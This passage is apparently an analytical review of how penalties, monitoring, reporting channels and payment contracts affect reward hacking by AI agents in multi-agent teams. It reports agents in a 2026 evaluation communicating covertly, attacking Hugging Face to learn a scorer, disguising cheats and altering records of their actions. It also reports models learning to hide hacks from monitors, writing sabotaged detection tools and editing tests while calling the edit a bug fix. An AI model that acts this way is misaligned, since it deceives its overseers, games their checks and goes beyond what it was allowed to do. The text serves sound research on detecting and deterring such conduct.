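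Suppose one of C's tests is faulty, so that no honest code can pass it. Accepted work pays 1, and admitting failure pays f. The orchestrator catches a hack with probability d, and C then loses P instead of gaining 1. On average, hacking pays more than admitting failure when

(1 − d) − dP > f

If f and P are both zero, hacking has a higher expected reward for C than admitting failure at any d below 1, because C gets nothing for honesty and loses nothing if caught. If d is 0.8, admitting failure becomes the better choice once P exceeds 0.25 or f exceeds 0.2, even if the other stays at zero.

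Solving for P gives the smallest penalty that removes the incentive, which is (1 − d − f)/d.

| Chance of catching a hack | Penalty needed if admitting failure pays 0 | Penalty needed if admitting failure pays 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | None |
| 80% | 0.25 | None |
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 9.0 | 7.0 |

Here d is the chance that C is penalized for the hack, which can be lower than the chance that somebody notices it. Suppose a verifier flags 80% of hacks but the orchestrator acts on only half of the flags, perhaps because it is reluctant to harm its peers. Then d falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the penalty needed rises from 0.25 to 1.5.

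Large penalties also hurt honest workers. If the check wrongly flags a fraction e of genuine solutions, solving the task honestly pays on average

1 − e(1 + P)

With e at 15%, a genuine solution is worth about 0.81 when P is 0.25, but −0.5 when P is 9. When P is 9, a worker that could solve the task would do better to admit failure without trying.

On a task that C can solve, honest work earns (d − e)(1 + P) more than hacking, before subtracting anything for effort. Here d and e are the rates at which the check flags hacks and honest work. The penalty's effect depends on the gap between them, so if the check flagged both equally often, no penalty would give C a reason to be honest. Rewarding admitted failure also has a drawback, since a worker may give up early if effort counts against its reward.

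The inequality applies differently in training and in use. In training, C doesn't need to know d or P, because the training procedure reinforces whatever behavior earned more reward on average, as long as C tries it often enough. In use, the weights are fixed, so a penalty can affect C only through what C reads.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a piece of data, the flag, as proof of success. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the vulnerability did not lead to the flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

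METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The agents coordinated among themselves. One ended up giving assignments to hundreds of others, but nobody had made it their orchestrator or asked it to judge their work. The incident is therefore evidence of how agents respond to a scoring rule, but little evidence of how they respond to a supervisor.

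Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors analysed that rule, according to the Romanian news site Financiarul, which was relaying a report in Fortune. An agent that could not solve its task got the same failing grade whether it admitted this or the evaluators caught it cheating. In the inequality, f and P were both zero. Knox thinks this equal grading was probably one reason for the agents' behaviour.

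METR found that the agents worked out within hours how to produce the correct flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained improperly. The agents acted as if detection were likely, although OpenAI ran no such check and the flags would have passed.

Expecting a check did not make the agents honest. With f and P at zero, a higher chance of detection lowers the expected payoff from hacking towards the payoff from admitting failure, but never below it. Agents could gain only by avoiding detection, and they put much of their effort into making cheats look legitimate. In METR's transcripts, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% succeeded in altering parts of it, always on a small scale as far as METR could see.

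Agents that had already seen an illegitimate flag called themselves "poisoned". They assumed the scorer would find the flag in their transcripts and disqualify them, even if they later produced a solution that looked legitimate. Other agents then recruited them for experiments that could ruin the recruits' runs but help the group. One recruiter told such an agent that it faced "NO scoring value loss". If disqualification is the only penalty, an agent that already expects it has no further reason to hold back. A scoring rule could avoid this by adding a penalty for each further violation, or by giving an agent credit for stopping and reporting what it has done.

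Factors other than the scoring rule also influenced the agents. METR found a general inclination to help other agents. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier*, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes one agent's reasoning for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it". Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, notes that 198 tasks no model had solved before made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of what the agents discussed on their channel.

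According to Gomez, OpenAI's review lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four contributing patterns and proposes rewarding agents in training for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely, which would raise f. The incident fits the inequality well, but we can't tell from it how the same agents would have behaved under a different grade.

### Giving the worker an honest way out

Gomez tested giving single agents in use an honest alternative to hacking. Eight models worked on nine programming problems from EvilGenie whose tests were wrong or rejected valid answers. Some agents had a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority, some had a written policy against editing the tests or hardcoding answers, and some had both. Each rate below comes from 360 runs.

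| What the agent had | Runs with hacking (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6 |
| A one-line instruction against hacking | 16.9 |
| The reporting tool | 15.0 |
| The written policy | 9.7 |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3 |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking. The two Gemini models accounted for all the remaining cases. With only the tool or only the policy, Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often than it had at the start.

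The easy exit did not appear to make agents give up more often. They solved 52.5% of the problems with both measures and 50.6% with neither, a difference well within chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro filed a report in more than half of its runs, and those runs lasted longer than its others. The reports also revealed faulty tests that a monitor of the agents' reasoning had missed.

With the reporting tool, the agents read that reporting a faulty test was a legitimate way to finish. The tool gave them no reward, so it didn't literally raise f. The size of the effect in other cases is uncertain, because Gomez kept only models that already hacked in at least 8% of runs, and hacking rates on the nine problems ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

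Agents also respond to what happens to honest teammates. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none that started with an empty record. These agents had seen no cheat to copy. Adding a note to the record that the test was faulty made agents less likely to copy an accepted cheat. With the note, GPT-4.1 copied the cheat 44% of the time instead of 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra 32% instead of 61%. GPT-5.6 Luna still copied it 81% of the time, compared with 95% without the note.

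For the billing job, this suggests that the orchestrator should treat a report of "I could not make this test pass, and here is why" differently from a plain failure, and let the other workers see the difference in treatment.

### Penalising flagged work or discarding it

During training, a developer who suspects that an attempt is a hack can either lower its reward or discard the attempt so it doesn't affect the weights. *Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, compares the two methods on one small model, Qwen3-4B.

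The model solved programming problems, and its prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate its code. It could cheat by defining a function with the same name that always passed. Before training, it cheated or tried to in 0.09% of attempts. After 200 training steps without safeguards, it cheated in about 79%.

In the penalty runs, the researchers subtracted the reward for a correct answer from every flagged attempt. In the screening runs, they removed flagged attempts from the update. Each approach used four kinds of monitor to flag attempts:

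- a perfect monitor based on the real tests;
- the same monitor with some verdicts flipped, to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%;
- a probe, which looks for signs of hacking in the model's internal activations;
- Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge.

With the perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Screening removed every full hack from training, but the researchers found that the model kept trying to replace the evaluation function in attempts that also solved the problem. Those attempts stayed in the training data, and the habit grew. Penalizing full hacks seems to have discouraged these related attempts as well.

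The difference was larger with imperfect monitors. Across all conditions, four screening runs ended with hacking above 20%, but only one penalty run did. With the judge, the model learned to hack in two of three screening runs. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the hacks, and penalties based on its judgments still gave some protection.

Penalties hurt the model's programming more than screening did. At the same monitor accuracy, screened models did about 2.3% better on problems without the loophole. The training method gives one reward to a whole answer, so penalizing a genuine solution pushes the model away from the good code in it, while screening only discards that solution. But when a poor monitor discards most of a batch, any hack the monitor misses has more influence on the update.

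A penalty equal to the reward for a correct answer only cancels what the hack earned. A caught hack then scores the same as an honest failure, so P in the inequality is zero. On a problem the model couldn't solve, hacking would still earn more reward on average than failing honestly whenever the monitor missed some hacks.

Most penalty runs avoided hacking anyway. One likely reason is that the model could solve some of the problems honestly, and the method compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. Another is that the model rarely hacked at first, so training had little to reinforce. In one or two runs, the researchers did see the penalty fail as the inequality predicts. Penalised hacks still earned more than the average attempt, so training reinforced them.

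*HACKTRACE* (2026) reports a similar case in which code that passed by cheating still earned a reward of 0.56 or 0.66 after the penalty, depending on the detector, while code that failed earned about −0.08. So cheating remained the best option on problems whose visible tests no honest solution could pass. Yet late in training, cheating made up only about 1% of results on held-out problems. The paper notes that the ranking of rewards alone doesn't determine what the model learns.

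In the same experiments, one detector took an average of 0.6 off the reward for honest solutions that passed, and later 0.75, while the other took almost nothing. The model trained with the harsher detector solved fewer held-out problems honestly (16.8% compared with 21.5%), but the difference could be due to chance.

All of this evidence concerns single agents with one task and one reward. In a team, the developer must also decide whose reward to cut. If the penalty for C's lookup table lowers the team's shared score, A and B lose reward too, and training makes their legitimate code less likely along with the lookup table.

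### How a penalty can train concealment

The inequality treats d as fixed, but a worker can often lower it. Suppose C can write an obvious lookup table that the orchestrator catches 80% of the time, or a disguised one that it catches 10% of the time. If P is 1 and f is zero, the expected reward is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 for the obvious table and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the disguised one. The penalty deters the obvious hack but leaves the disguised one as C's best choice. P would have to exceed 9 to deter both, and at a false-flag rate of 15%, a penalty that large would give even genuine solutions a negative expected reward.

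A model can learn to hide its hacks during training without intending to deceive. The monitor catches some hacks and misses others, and the missed ones get higher reward. Over many updates, the model's hacks come to resemble the ones the monitor misses.

The best-known demonstration is from 2025. As Vaid summarises it, Baker and colleagues used a monitor that detected reward hacking in programming tasks by reading the agents' reasoning. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward, which turned it into another proxy score. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept hacking but wrote reasoning that concealed their intent.

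According to Vaid's summary of a 2026 study by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, agents can learn to conceal hacking even when developers penalise only their actions, not their reasoning, and the concealed hacking carried over to tasks outside training. Leaving the reasoning unpenalised may still reduce the pressure to hide, but a developer can't assume that it keeps the reasoning honest.

*Steering RL Training* found weaker signs of the same thing. In runs where the model learned to hack, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one run the answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at judging long answers. In another, the model added more comments that misdescribed its code. This second run is hard to interpret because the write-up lists it under the probe penalty but elsewhere reports no run that learned to hack under that penalty. There were also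 too few runs to show that the model was evading the monitors.

In the July incident, by contrast, agents that planned to alter the record of their actions described those plans openly in their reasoning. METR isn't sure why they expected the scorer to ignore that reasoning. It suggests that, because OpenAI tries not to train on its models' reasoning, the agents may never have learned to guard it. According to Gomez, OpenAI concluded that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, but the monitors were not running during these evaluations.

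This is one reason to use a worker's reasoning to find hacks but not to set rewards. It also means that a drop in flags doesn't show that a penalty is working, since workers that learned to hide their hacks would also be flagged less. To tell whether workers are hacking less or just hiding it, a developer needs a measure of hacking that isn't used to set the penalty. In its probe runs, *Steering RL Training* used the probe's verdict to set the penalty and measured hacking separately with the real tests. The 0% hacking rate after those runs is therefore a real reduction, at least for that one trick.

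### Forbidding or permitting hacks during training

Developers can also change what they tell the model about hacking in a training prompt. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model information on how to manipulate its rewards and trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat.

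The model's behaviour changed in other areas too. It considered harmful goals and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help with their safety study, it wrote a deliberately weak detection tool. Further training on human feedback made it behave well in chat but left it misaligned in programming work.

The researchers then varied the prompt. The wider misbehaviour was much worse when the prompt strictly forbade hacking and the model learned to hack anyway, but it fell sharply when the prompt presented hacking as allowed. Anthropic calls the second approach inoculation prompting and says it uses this when training Claude, as a backstop against hacks that its monitors miss.

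The proposed explanation is that if the prompt forbids hacking, every rewarded hack also reinforces breaking a rule, and that lesson may spread to lying and sabotage. If the prompt allows hacking, the same code breaks no rule. In the billing job, C would learn in the first case to ignore the orchestrator when that earns reward, and in the second to use a lookup table when the orchestrator permits it.

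Inoculation prompting is meant to stop the harm from spreading, but it doesn't necessarily stop the hacking itself. *Steering RL Training* tested whether it does by training Qwen3-4B with prompts that invited the hack, then removing them. The protection was incomplete and varied widely between runs, with some models hacking little afterwards and others having learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also reduced programming performance the most.

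The two sets of results are compatible because one measures sabotage and deception and the other measures the hack itself. Penalties and inoculation can also work together. According to *Steering RL Training*, Anthropic found that penalising hacks with a perfect monitor was another effective way to prevent the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation then matters most for hacks that a real monitor misses.

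A clear prohibition on hacking can be harmful in training, but it usually helps in deployment, as Gomez's written policy did. Once the weights are fixed, rewarded hacks no longer change the model, so none of this means that an orchestrator should tell its workers that hacking is fine.

### Threats and monitoring in use

An orchestrator can tell workers that somebody is watching, or remind them of earlier failures. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested the first approach in 420 teams. Each team had three agents built on the same model and a scripted fourth member. Every agent had a programming task with one test that contradicted the instructions. The study told half of the teams that a human auditor would review their chat.

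The agents had orders not to discuss their tasks with each other. The notice about the auditor doubled this prohibited discussion, although it was meant to make them obey. An exploratory analysis found only somewhat less cheating in the monitored teams. The notice may have drawn attention to the chat, or agents may have wanted the auditor to read their own account. The notice also mentioned no consequence, and the auditor was reviewing the chat, not the code, so the experiment tested surveillance without a penalty.

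The scripted teammate had a clearer influence. When it said it had left the faulty test failing and explained why, 55.7% of agents cheated, compared with 62.9% when it said nothing. When it admitted to cheating and claimed everyone does it, 66.2% cheated. These averages understate the effect on models that could be swayed, because they include models that almost always or almost never cheat.

In every prompt in this experiment, Ozer and colleagues also told the agent that its previous three attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised them. They included this because it was the only kind of pressure that had raised cheating in their earlier tests. An orchestrator that sends work back with a reprimand puts a worker in much the same position.

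*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports on cheating by single agents given impossible programming tasks. Pressure in the prompt multiplied the odds of cheating by 1.76, which would raise a rate of 50% to about 64%. A cue that somebody was checking multiplied the odds by 0.60, which would lower a rate of 50% to about 38%, but this result fell just short of statistical significance. The agent clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 27% of the cheating runs that the paper examined. One model edited the test file after being explicitly told not to, and described the edit as a bug fix.

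These results and the July incident provide little evidence that threats alone stop workers from hacking. The agents in that incident took the prospect of disqualification seriously, and many responded by working to hide their cheating. A threat seems more likely to help if the worker also has an honest way to finish the task.

### Reputation, exclusion and replacement

An orchestrator can keep a record of each worker's flagged work and give flagged workers less weight, fewer jobs or none. In the simplest version, it removes a worker after a set number of flags. The table shows calculated rather than measured results over ten jobs, for a verifier that flags 90% of hacks and 15% of honest work, assuming its errors are independent.

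| Rule | Honest worker removed | Worker that hacks one job in five removed | Worker that always hacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove after one flag | 80% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| Remove after three flags | 18% | 62% | Over 99.9% |
| Remove after five flags | 1% | 15% | Over 99.9% |

Any of these rules would remove a worker that always hacks, but a rule lenient enough to keep honest workers would also keep most workers that hack occasionally. Occasional hacking is the more realistic case if hacking is a random tendency of the model, as Prasad and colleagues suggest.

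A more gradual scheme could multiply a worker's weight by 0.7 after each flag and let it recover slowly after clean work. One wrong flag would do an honest worker little harm, and a flagged worker could restore its standing honestly. The poisoned agents in July expected to be disqualified even for a later solution that looked legitimate, and they often looked for ways to erase the evidence instead.

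Any such record is only as reliable as the scores it is based on. In the study by Hu and colleagues, several orchestrators gave a hacking worker more jobs because its inflated pass rate made it look reliable. A reputation based on visible tests would rank C above B. Using hidden tests or spot checks instead would make it more informative, but it would still favour a worker whose hacks those checks missed.

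Exclusion and replacement improve the team's output by filtering out workers that hack, but they don't change the workers themselves. A fresh copy of the same model is likely to hack as often as C did, unless C learned to hack from its teammates' code.

Rejection with feedback could in principle do more, because the worker can read the reason and respond to it. When Hu and colleagues sent verifiers' rejections back to the team, fewer hacks reached delivery, but this would happen whether the workers hacked less or the verifier blocked their hacks. Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer measured what other agents did after seeing a rejected cheat, not what the rejected agent did next. Ozer and colleagues did not reject any agent's work, since the earlier failures existed only in the prompt.

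To test this directly, researchers could catch a worker hacking, apply one of several sanctions, and then give it a new task with a different loophole and no visible monitor. Hidden tests would measure whether it hacked again. One group of workers would keep the sanction in their context, while another would start with a fresh context, with the sanction reflected only in the orchestrator's record. If only the first group hacked less, the sanction would be working as an instruction that lasts as long as the worker can read it. If neither group hacked less but the team's output still improved, the orchestrator would only be filtering.

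## What payment schemes would make honest work worthwhile for a worker?

Penalties make a caught hack less rewarding. An orchestrator could also set rewards so that doing the job properly earns a worker more than taking a shortcut. Economists study this problem in principal-agent theory, where a principal gives a job to an agent but can't see everything the agent knows or does. Here the orchestrator is the principal and the worker is the agent.

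*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that principal-agent theory fits teams of LLM agents because they combine private information with conflicting goals. Some of that information concerns the worker's hidden type, meaning what it was like before it got the job. For example, C's model may already have learned to hack in training. Economists call the resulting problem adverse selection. Other private information concerns hidden action, such as C opening the test file unobserved, which creates moral hazard. Screening workers in advance can help with hidden type, while monitoring and payment by results are the usual answers to hidden action. Agency loss is the gap between the outcome the principal wanted and the one it gets.

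Rauba and colleagues illustrate payment by results with a goldmine. The owner can't see whether the miner works hard. A good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage, the miner gains nothing from effort and shirks, so the owner can expect $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile, and the owner expects about $1,433 after paying it. (If the paper's effort cost of 10 is in dollars, a $30 bonus would already be enough.)

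There is strong reason to think that workers have private information, since an orchestrator usually sees little of how a worker reached its result. The evidence that their goals conflict with the orchestrator's is weaker. Rauba and colleagues rely mainly on experiments in which models schemed, for instance when threatened with replacement, and a worker writing a currency conversion may have no such motive. A payment scheme can only work if the worker's behaviour responds to payment.

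### When a worker has something like a payoff

In training, the reward serves as payment. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, call an agent "incentivized" toward a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely, whether or not the model reasons about rewards. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, likewise require only that a model behaves as if it were maximising something. They suggest testing this by checking whether its choices stay consistent when budgets and prices change.

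Paying a worker a share of its score has a different effect in training than in a labour market. GRPO rescales rewards, so cutting every reward to a fifth doesn't change what the worker learns. The size of the share matters only if the reward includes another term that doesn't shrink with it, such as a penalty for using tokens.

Once a model is deployed, a prompt can state a payoff, but the model may not act on it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, found that some models follow a stated payoff almost exactly, while others understand it but do something else.

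The payment can also go to a company that runs the worker, which has ordinary financial motives and chooses the model, the token budget and the instructions. Most of the theory on paying for AI work covers this case. If a worker has fixed weights, no stated score and no paid owner, a payment is only an entry in the orchestrator's records.

### Paying by the token

Providers commonly charge a fixed price per token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that this gives them a reason to misreport the count, because the same text can be divided into tokens in more than one way. In an example from *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025), a model answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens. A provider could report six tokens and charge 50% more, and the user would see the same answer.

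The auditing paper proposes a trusted third party with access to the model's next-token probabilities. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* instead proposes charging by the character, which removes the incentive to misreport how the text was divided into tokens because the division doesn't change the number of characters. Providers could still earn more by padding the output.

Neither price depends on whether the work is good. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) points out that a worker paid by the token gains from writing too much, overthinking easy problems and secretly using a cheaper model. C's lookup table would earn as much as a real currency conversion of the same length.

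The alternative is to pay for quality. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024), the user commits in advance to a payment for each quality score an evaluator might give. Sreenivas and Larson study the simplest such schedule, a linear contract, which pays the worker a fixed share of the measured value of its output.

### The best share for one model

Let q be the quality of the work, measured as the percentage of correct answers. The worker receives αq, where α is its reward share, and the orchestrator keeps (1 − α)q. The worker pays for its own tokens. It chooses how many to use, x, and the orchestrator can't see x.

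Sreenivas and Larson assume that quality rises quickly with the first tokens and then levels off at a ceiling M:

q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx))

A larger k means that quality approaches the ceiling sooner. If each token costs p, the worker's profit is αq(x) − px. The worker adds tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns:

αMk e^(−kx) = p

Let τ = p/(Mk). A worker with a share of τ or less won't use any tokens, because even the first one costs at least as much as it earns. Above τ, solving the equation for x and substituting the result into q gives

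x = (1/k) ln(α/τ) and q = M(1 − τ/α)

The orchestrator therefore keeps M(1 − α)(1 − τ/α). Giving the worker a higher share α improves the work but leaves the orchestrator a smaller part of its value, and the orchestrator keeps the most when α = √τ.

With τ = 0.04, the best share is 0.2, and quality reaches 80% of the ceiling. The table shows the results for other shares when the ceiling is 100.

| Worker's share | Quality | Orchestrator keeps | Worker's profit after tokens |
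|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 60 | 54 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 64 | 9.6 |
| 0.4 | 90 | 54 | 26.8 |
| 1.0 | 96 | 0 | 83.1 |

At a share of 0.2, the two together gain 73.6. They would gain 83.1 if the worker kept everything and chose its effort accordingly. The difference, about 11% of the possible gain, is the agency loss.

A flat fee on top of the share doesn't improve the work, because the worker gets it regardless of effort. If the worker could pay the orchestrator a fee of 83.1 in advance, the orchestrator could give the worker the full value of the output and lose nothing. Sreenivas and Larson call this "selling the firm" and note that it isn't always realistic. The scheme is impossible if the worker can't make payments.

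Checking the work at a fixed cost doesn't change the best share either. It only lowers what the orchestrator keeps, so with these numbers, hiring the worker is worthwhile if the check costs less than 64.

### The share that buys a better model

The worker may also have a choice of models. Suppose one is cheap but limited, while the other can produce better work but needs a larger share before it is worth running. At low shares, the worker earns more with the cheap model. As the share rises, the extra quality becomes worth more to the worker, and at a threshold θ the worker switches to the better model. If the better model is worth running at a lower share than the cheap one, the worker always uses the better model.

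Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curve to six small open-weight models on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions from many fields. They added a parameter for the number of tokens each model uses before it gets anything right. The fitted curves accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy.

The fitted values for Llama 3.2 on MATH show why the threshold matters. The 1B model has an accuracy ceiling of 50%. The 3B model has a ceiling of 82%, but its tokens cost four times as much. If the worker had only the 3B model, the best share to offer would be about 0.23. At that share, a worker with both models would use the 1B model, because it switches to the 3B model only at 0.367. If the orchestrator offers about 0.14, it gets 43% accuracy from the 1B model and keeps 37 points after paying the worker. If it offers 0.367, it gets about 70%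 from the 3B model and keeps 45 points, so both are better off with the higher share.

In the experiments, a simple learning algorithm chose the model and token budget and learned from its profits over 2,000 rounds. The table compares the predicted thresholds with the ones it learned.

| Cheaper and more expensive model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
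|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 0.367 | 0.409 | 0.589 | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B and 7B | 0.731 | 0.817 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | 0.255 | 0.286 | 0.339 | 0.286 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.419 | 0.388 | 0.520 | 0.592 |
| Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B | No switch | No switch | No switch | No switch |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | Always Gemma | Always Gemma | 0.410 | 0.409 |

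A second algorithm, acting as the orchestrator, also learned shares close to the predicted best ones.

This agreement supports the mathematics, but it is little evidence of how LLM workers respond to pay. The algorithm made the economic decisions, and the language models only answered questions. Sreenivas and Larson also gave the algorithm inputs chosen to match the theory and set most prices so that a switch would occur. When three larger LLMs made the decisions instead, they chose the better model more often as the share rose, but used fewer tokens than would have been most profitable.

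### What the same contract pays for faking

The contract assumes that the orchestrator measures quality correctly, which Sreenivas and Larson could do because they knew the answers. Suppose a worker can instead add g points to its measured quality at a cost of c to itself. Faking pays when

αg > c

If C can add 20 points by faking, at a cost of 3, then faking isn't worthwhile at a share of 0.1, where it earns only 2 more. It becomes worthwhile at a share of 0.2, where it earns 4 more. Raising the share to get more effort can therefore also lead to more faking.

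C's lookup table goes further because it replaces the work entirely. It gets a measured quality of 100 for almost no tokens. In the example with τ = 0.04, its advantage over honest work, before subtracting the cost of faking, is

100τ[1 + ln(α/τ)]

This grows with the share, so no share makes honest work the better choice if faking costs nothing and nobody checks. Honest work can become more profitable if the orchestrator sometimes catches the fake and withholds payment. The last column gives the chance of detection at which this happens, assuming that faking costs nothing and the check never flags honest work.

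| Worker's share | Advantage of faking with no check | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.7 | 77% |
| 0.2 | 10.4 | 52% |
| 0.4 | 13.2 | 33% |

When a check is in place, a higher share makes honesty easier to sustain because the worker has more profit from honest work to lose. Raising C's share could therefore discourage cheating if the orchestrator often runs hidden tests, but it would pay C more to cheat if the orchestrator relies on the visible tests.

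Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the general version of this problem in 1991. When a job has several parts and pay depends on only some of them, people shift their effort to those parts. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that it also matters how the parts interact. Two parts are substitutes if effort on one makes the other harder, and complements if it makes the other easier. A real currency conversion also passes the visible tests, so paying the worker to pass them can encourage useful work. It becomes a problem when the worker can pass them in a way that contributes nothing to the rest of the job.

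Wang and Huang apply the multitask result to AI. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N aspects of quality, of which the evaluator measures only K. The agent gives each aspect a weight:

- measured aspects: λr + (1 − λ)w
- unmeasured aspects: (1 − λ)w

Here w is the aspect's true importance, r is its weight in the score, and λ is how much the agent pursues the score rather than the true goal. Dividing the agent's weight by w gives the paper's "distortion index".

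Suppose a conversion has two equally important aspects, passing the visible tests and handling other amounts, each with w = 1. If λ is 0.5 and the tests have r = 0.8, the agent's weights are 0.9 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent puts 76% of its effort into the tests, although an even split would be best.

Wang and Huang state that a measured aspect with an index below 1 gets too little effort. This example contradicts them. The tests have an index of 0.9 but get too much effort, because the worker moves effort to them from the unmeasured aspect. The index can still help to compare equally important aspects, but 1 does not reliably separate too little effort from too much.

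They also argue that tools make the problem worse, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, 10 tools create 55 aspects of quality and 20 create 210, so an evaluator that covers three aspects per tool would go from covering 55% of them to 29%. This result is theoretical and assumes that a check can't cover many aspects at once, though a good end-to-end test might. The model also describes neglect more than active cheating, such as C's lookup table, which has no real conversion behind it.

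### Paying a team for help that benefits someone else

In a team, moral hazard arises even when the orchestrator measures the result correctly. According to Malenfant's summary, Holmström showed in 1982 that if a team divides exactly what it produces and nobody can observe individual effort, no division generally makes everyone work as much as they should. Each member would have to receive the full value of its own extra effort, but the shares can only add up to one. This limit applies when the workers' owners divide real money, but it need not apply in training, where rewards are just numbers and a developer can give every worker the full team score.

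Malenfant's Dialogue Moral Hazard Game tests how LLMs act in this situation. Two agents each face several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't find its own unsafe option, but it can look up its partner's and post a warning. Doing so costs k and means giving up the chance to earn 0.35 for a simple task of its own. Both agents then choose, and the team succeeds if each picks the best safe option.

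To isolate the effect of pay, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script, so that the team succeeded if the agent checked and failed otherwise. Team success was worth 1 in total, and the agent received a share α of it. Checking therefore pays for the agent when α exceeds

α\* = 0.35 + k

When k is 0.1, the break-even share is 0.45. At a lower share, checking still benefits the team but leaves the agent worse off.

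Each of five models made 3,015 decisions at nine values of k. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030. The table shows how often they checked when checking would lose them 0.05, make no difference or gain them 0.05.

| Model | Small loss (%) | Break-even (%) | Small gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 68.9 | 100.0 |
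| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 checked more than half the time at every combination of share and cost. Fable checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking would lead to a loss, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In its visible explanations, it sometimes accepted the loss to protect the other agent. Opus also checked in 46.3% of all losing decisions but only 14.8% of those just below break-even, so it must have checked more often when the loss was larger, a pattern its small average error does not show.

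A model that follows its stated pay will check whenever its share is high enough, but it will stop when the share is too low, even if the team suffers. If a model ignores its pay, it may help even when unpaid, but a better contract won't improve its work.

Willingness to check was not a fixed trait either. With a real partner and a checking cost of 0.1, Fable checked 26.7% of the time and its teams never succeeded, while Sol checked every time and always succeeded. With equal shares, an individual stops gaining from checking at a cost of 0.15, but Sol still checked 70% of the time at 0.30. That is the cost at which both agents do as well by ignoring each other, so Sol seems to have followed the team's interest in the full game and its own interest in the scripted one.

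### When optimisation removes the check

Malenfant then used GEPA, an existing method in which a model uses its past attempts and their scores to rewrite its own instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The new instructions had come to rely on a pattern that Malenfant had deliberately built into the game. The option with the highest visible value was always unsafe, so an agent could choose the next highest without looking anything up. When Malenfant changed the pattern but kept the same instructions, success fell to 12.5% if the visible values no longer indicated which option was unsafe, and to zero if the lowest-valued option was the unsafe one.

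Before the change, Opus also reached 100% team success with each of three optimised prompts, so that measure could not distinguish them. One prompt required checking every time and kept working after the change. The other two had almost eliminated checking and failed as Muse's did.

Malenfant's remedy, CREDIT, rewards a check only for improving the result. It creates several versions of each game that look identical but have different unsafe options, so no rule based on the visible values can solve them all. It replays each version with the check and with the best alternative to checking, and records the difference in score after all costs. The credit is the smallest difference across the versions, or zero if that difference is negative or the agent failed to check in any of them. For example, if a check gains 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 in four versions, the credit is 0.2, but if the last figure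 were −0.1, it would be zero.

The table shows Muse's team success under the three arrangements.

| Muse's instructions | Original pattern (%) | No pattern (%) | Reversed pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 22.2 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| After GEPA | 100.0 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| After CREDIT | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

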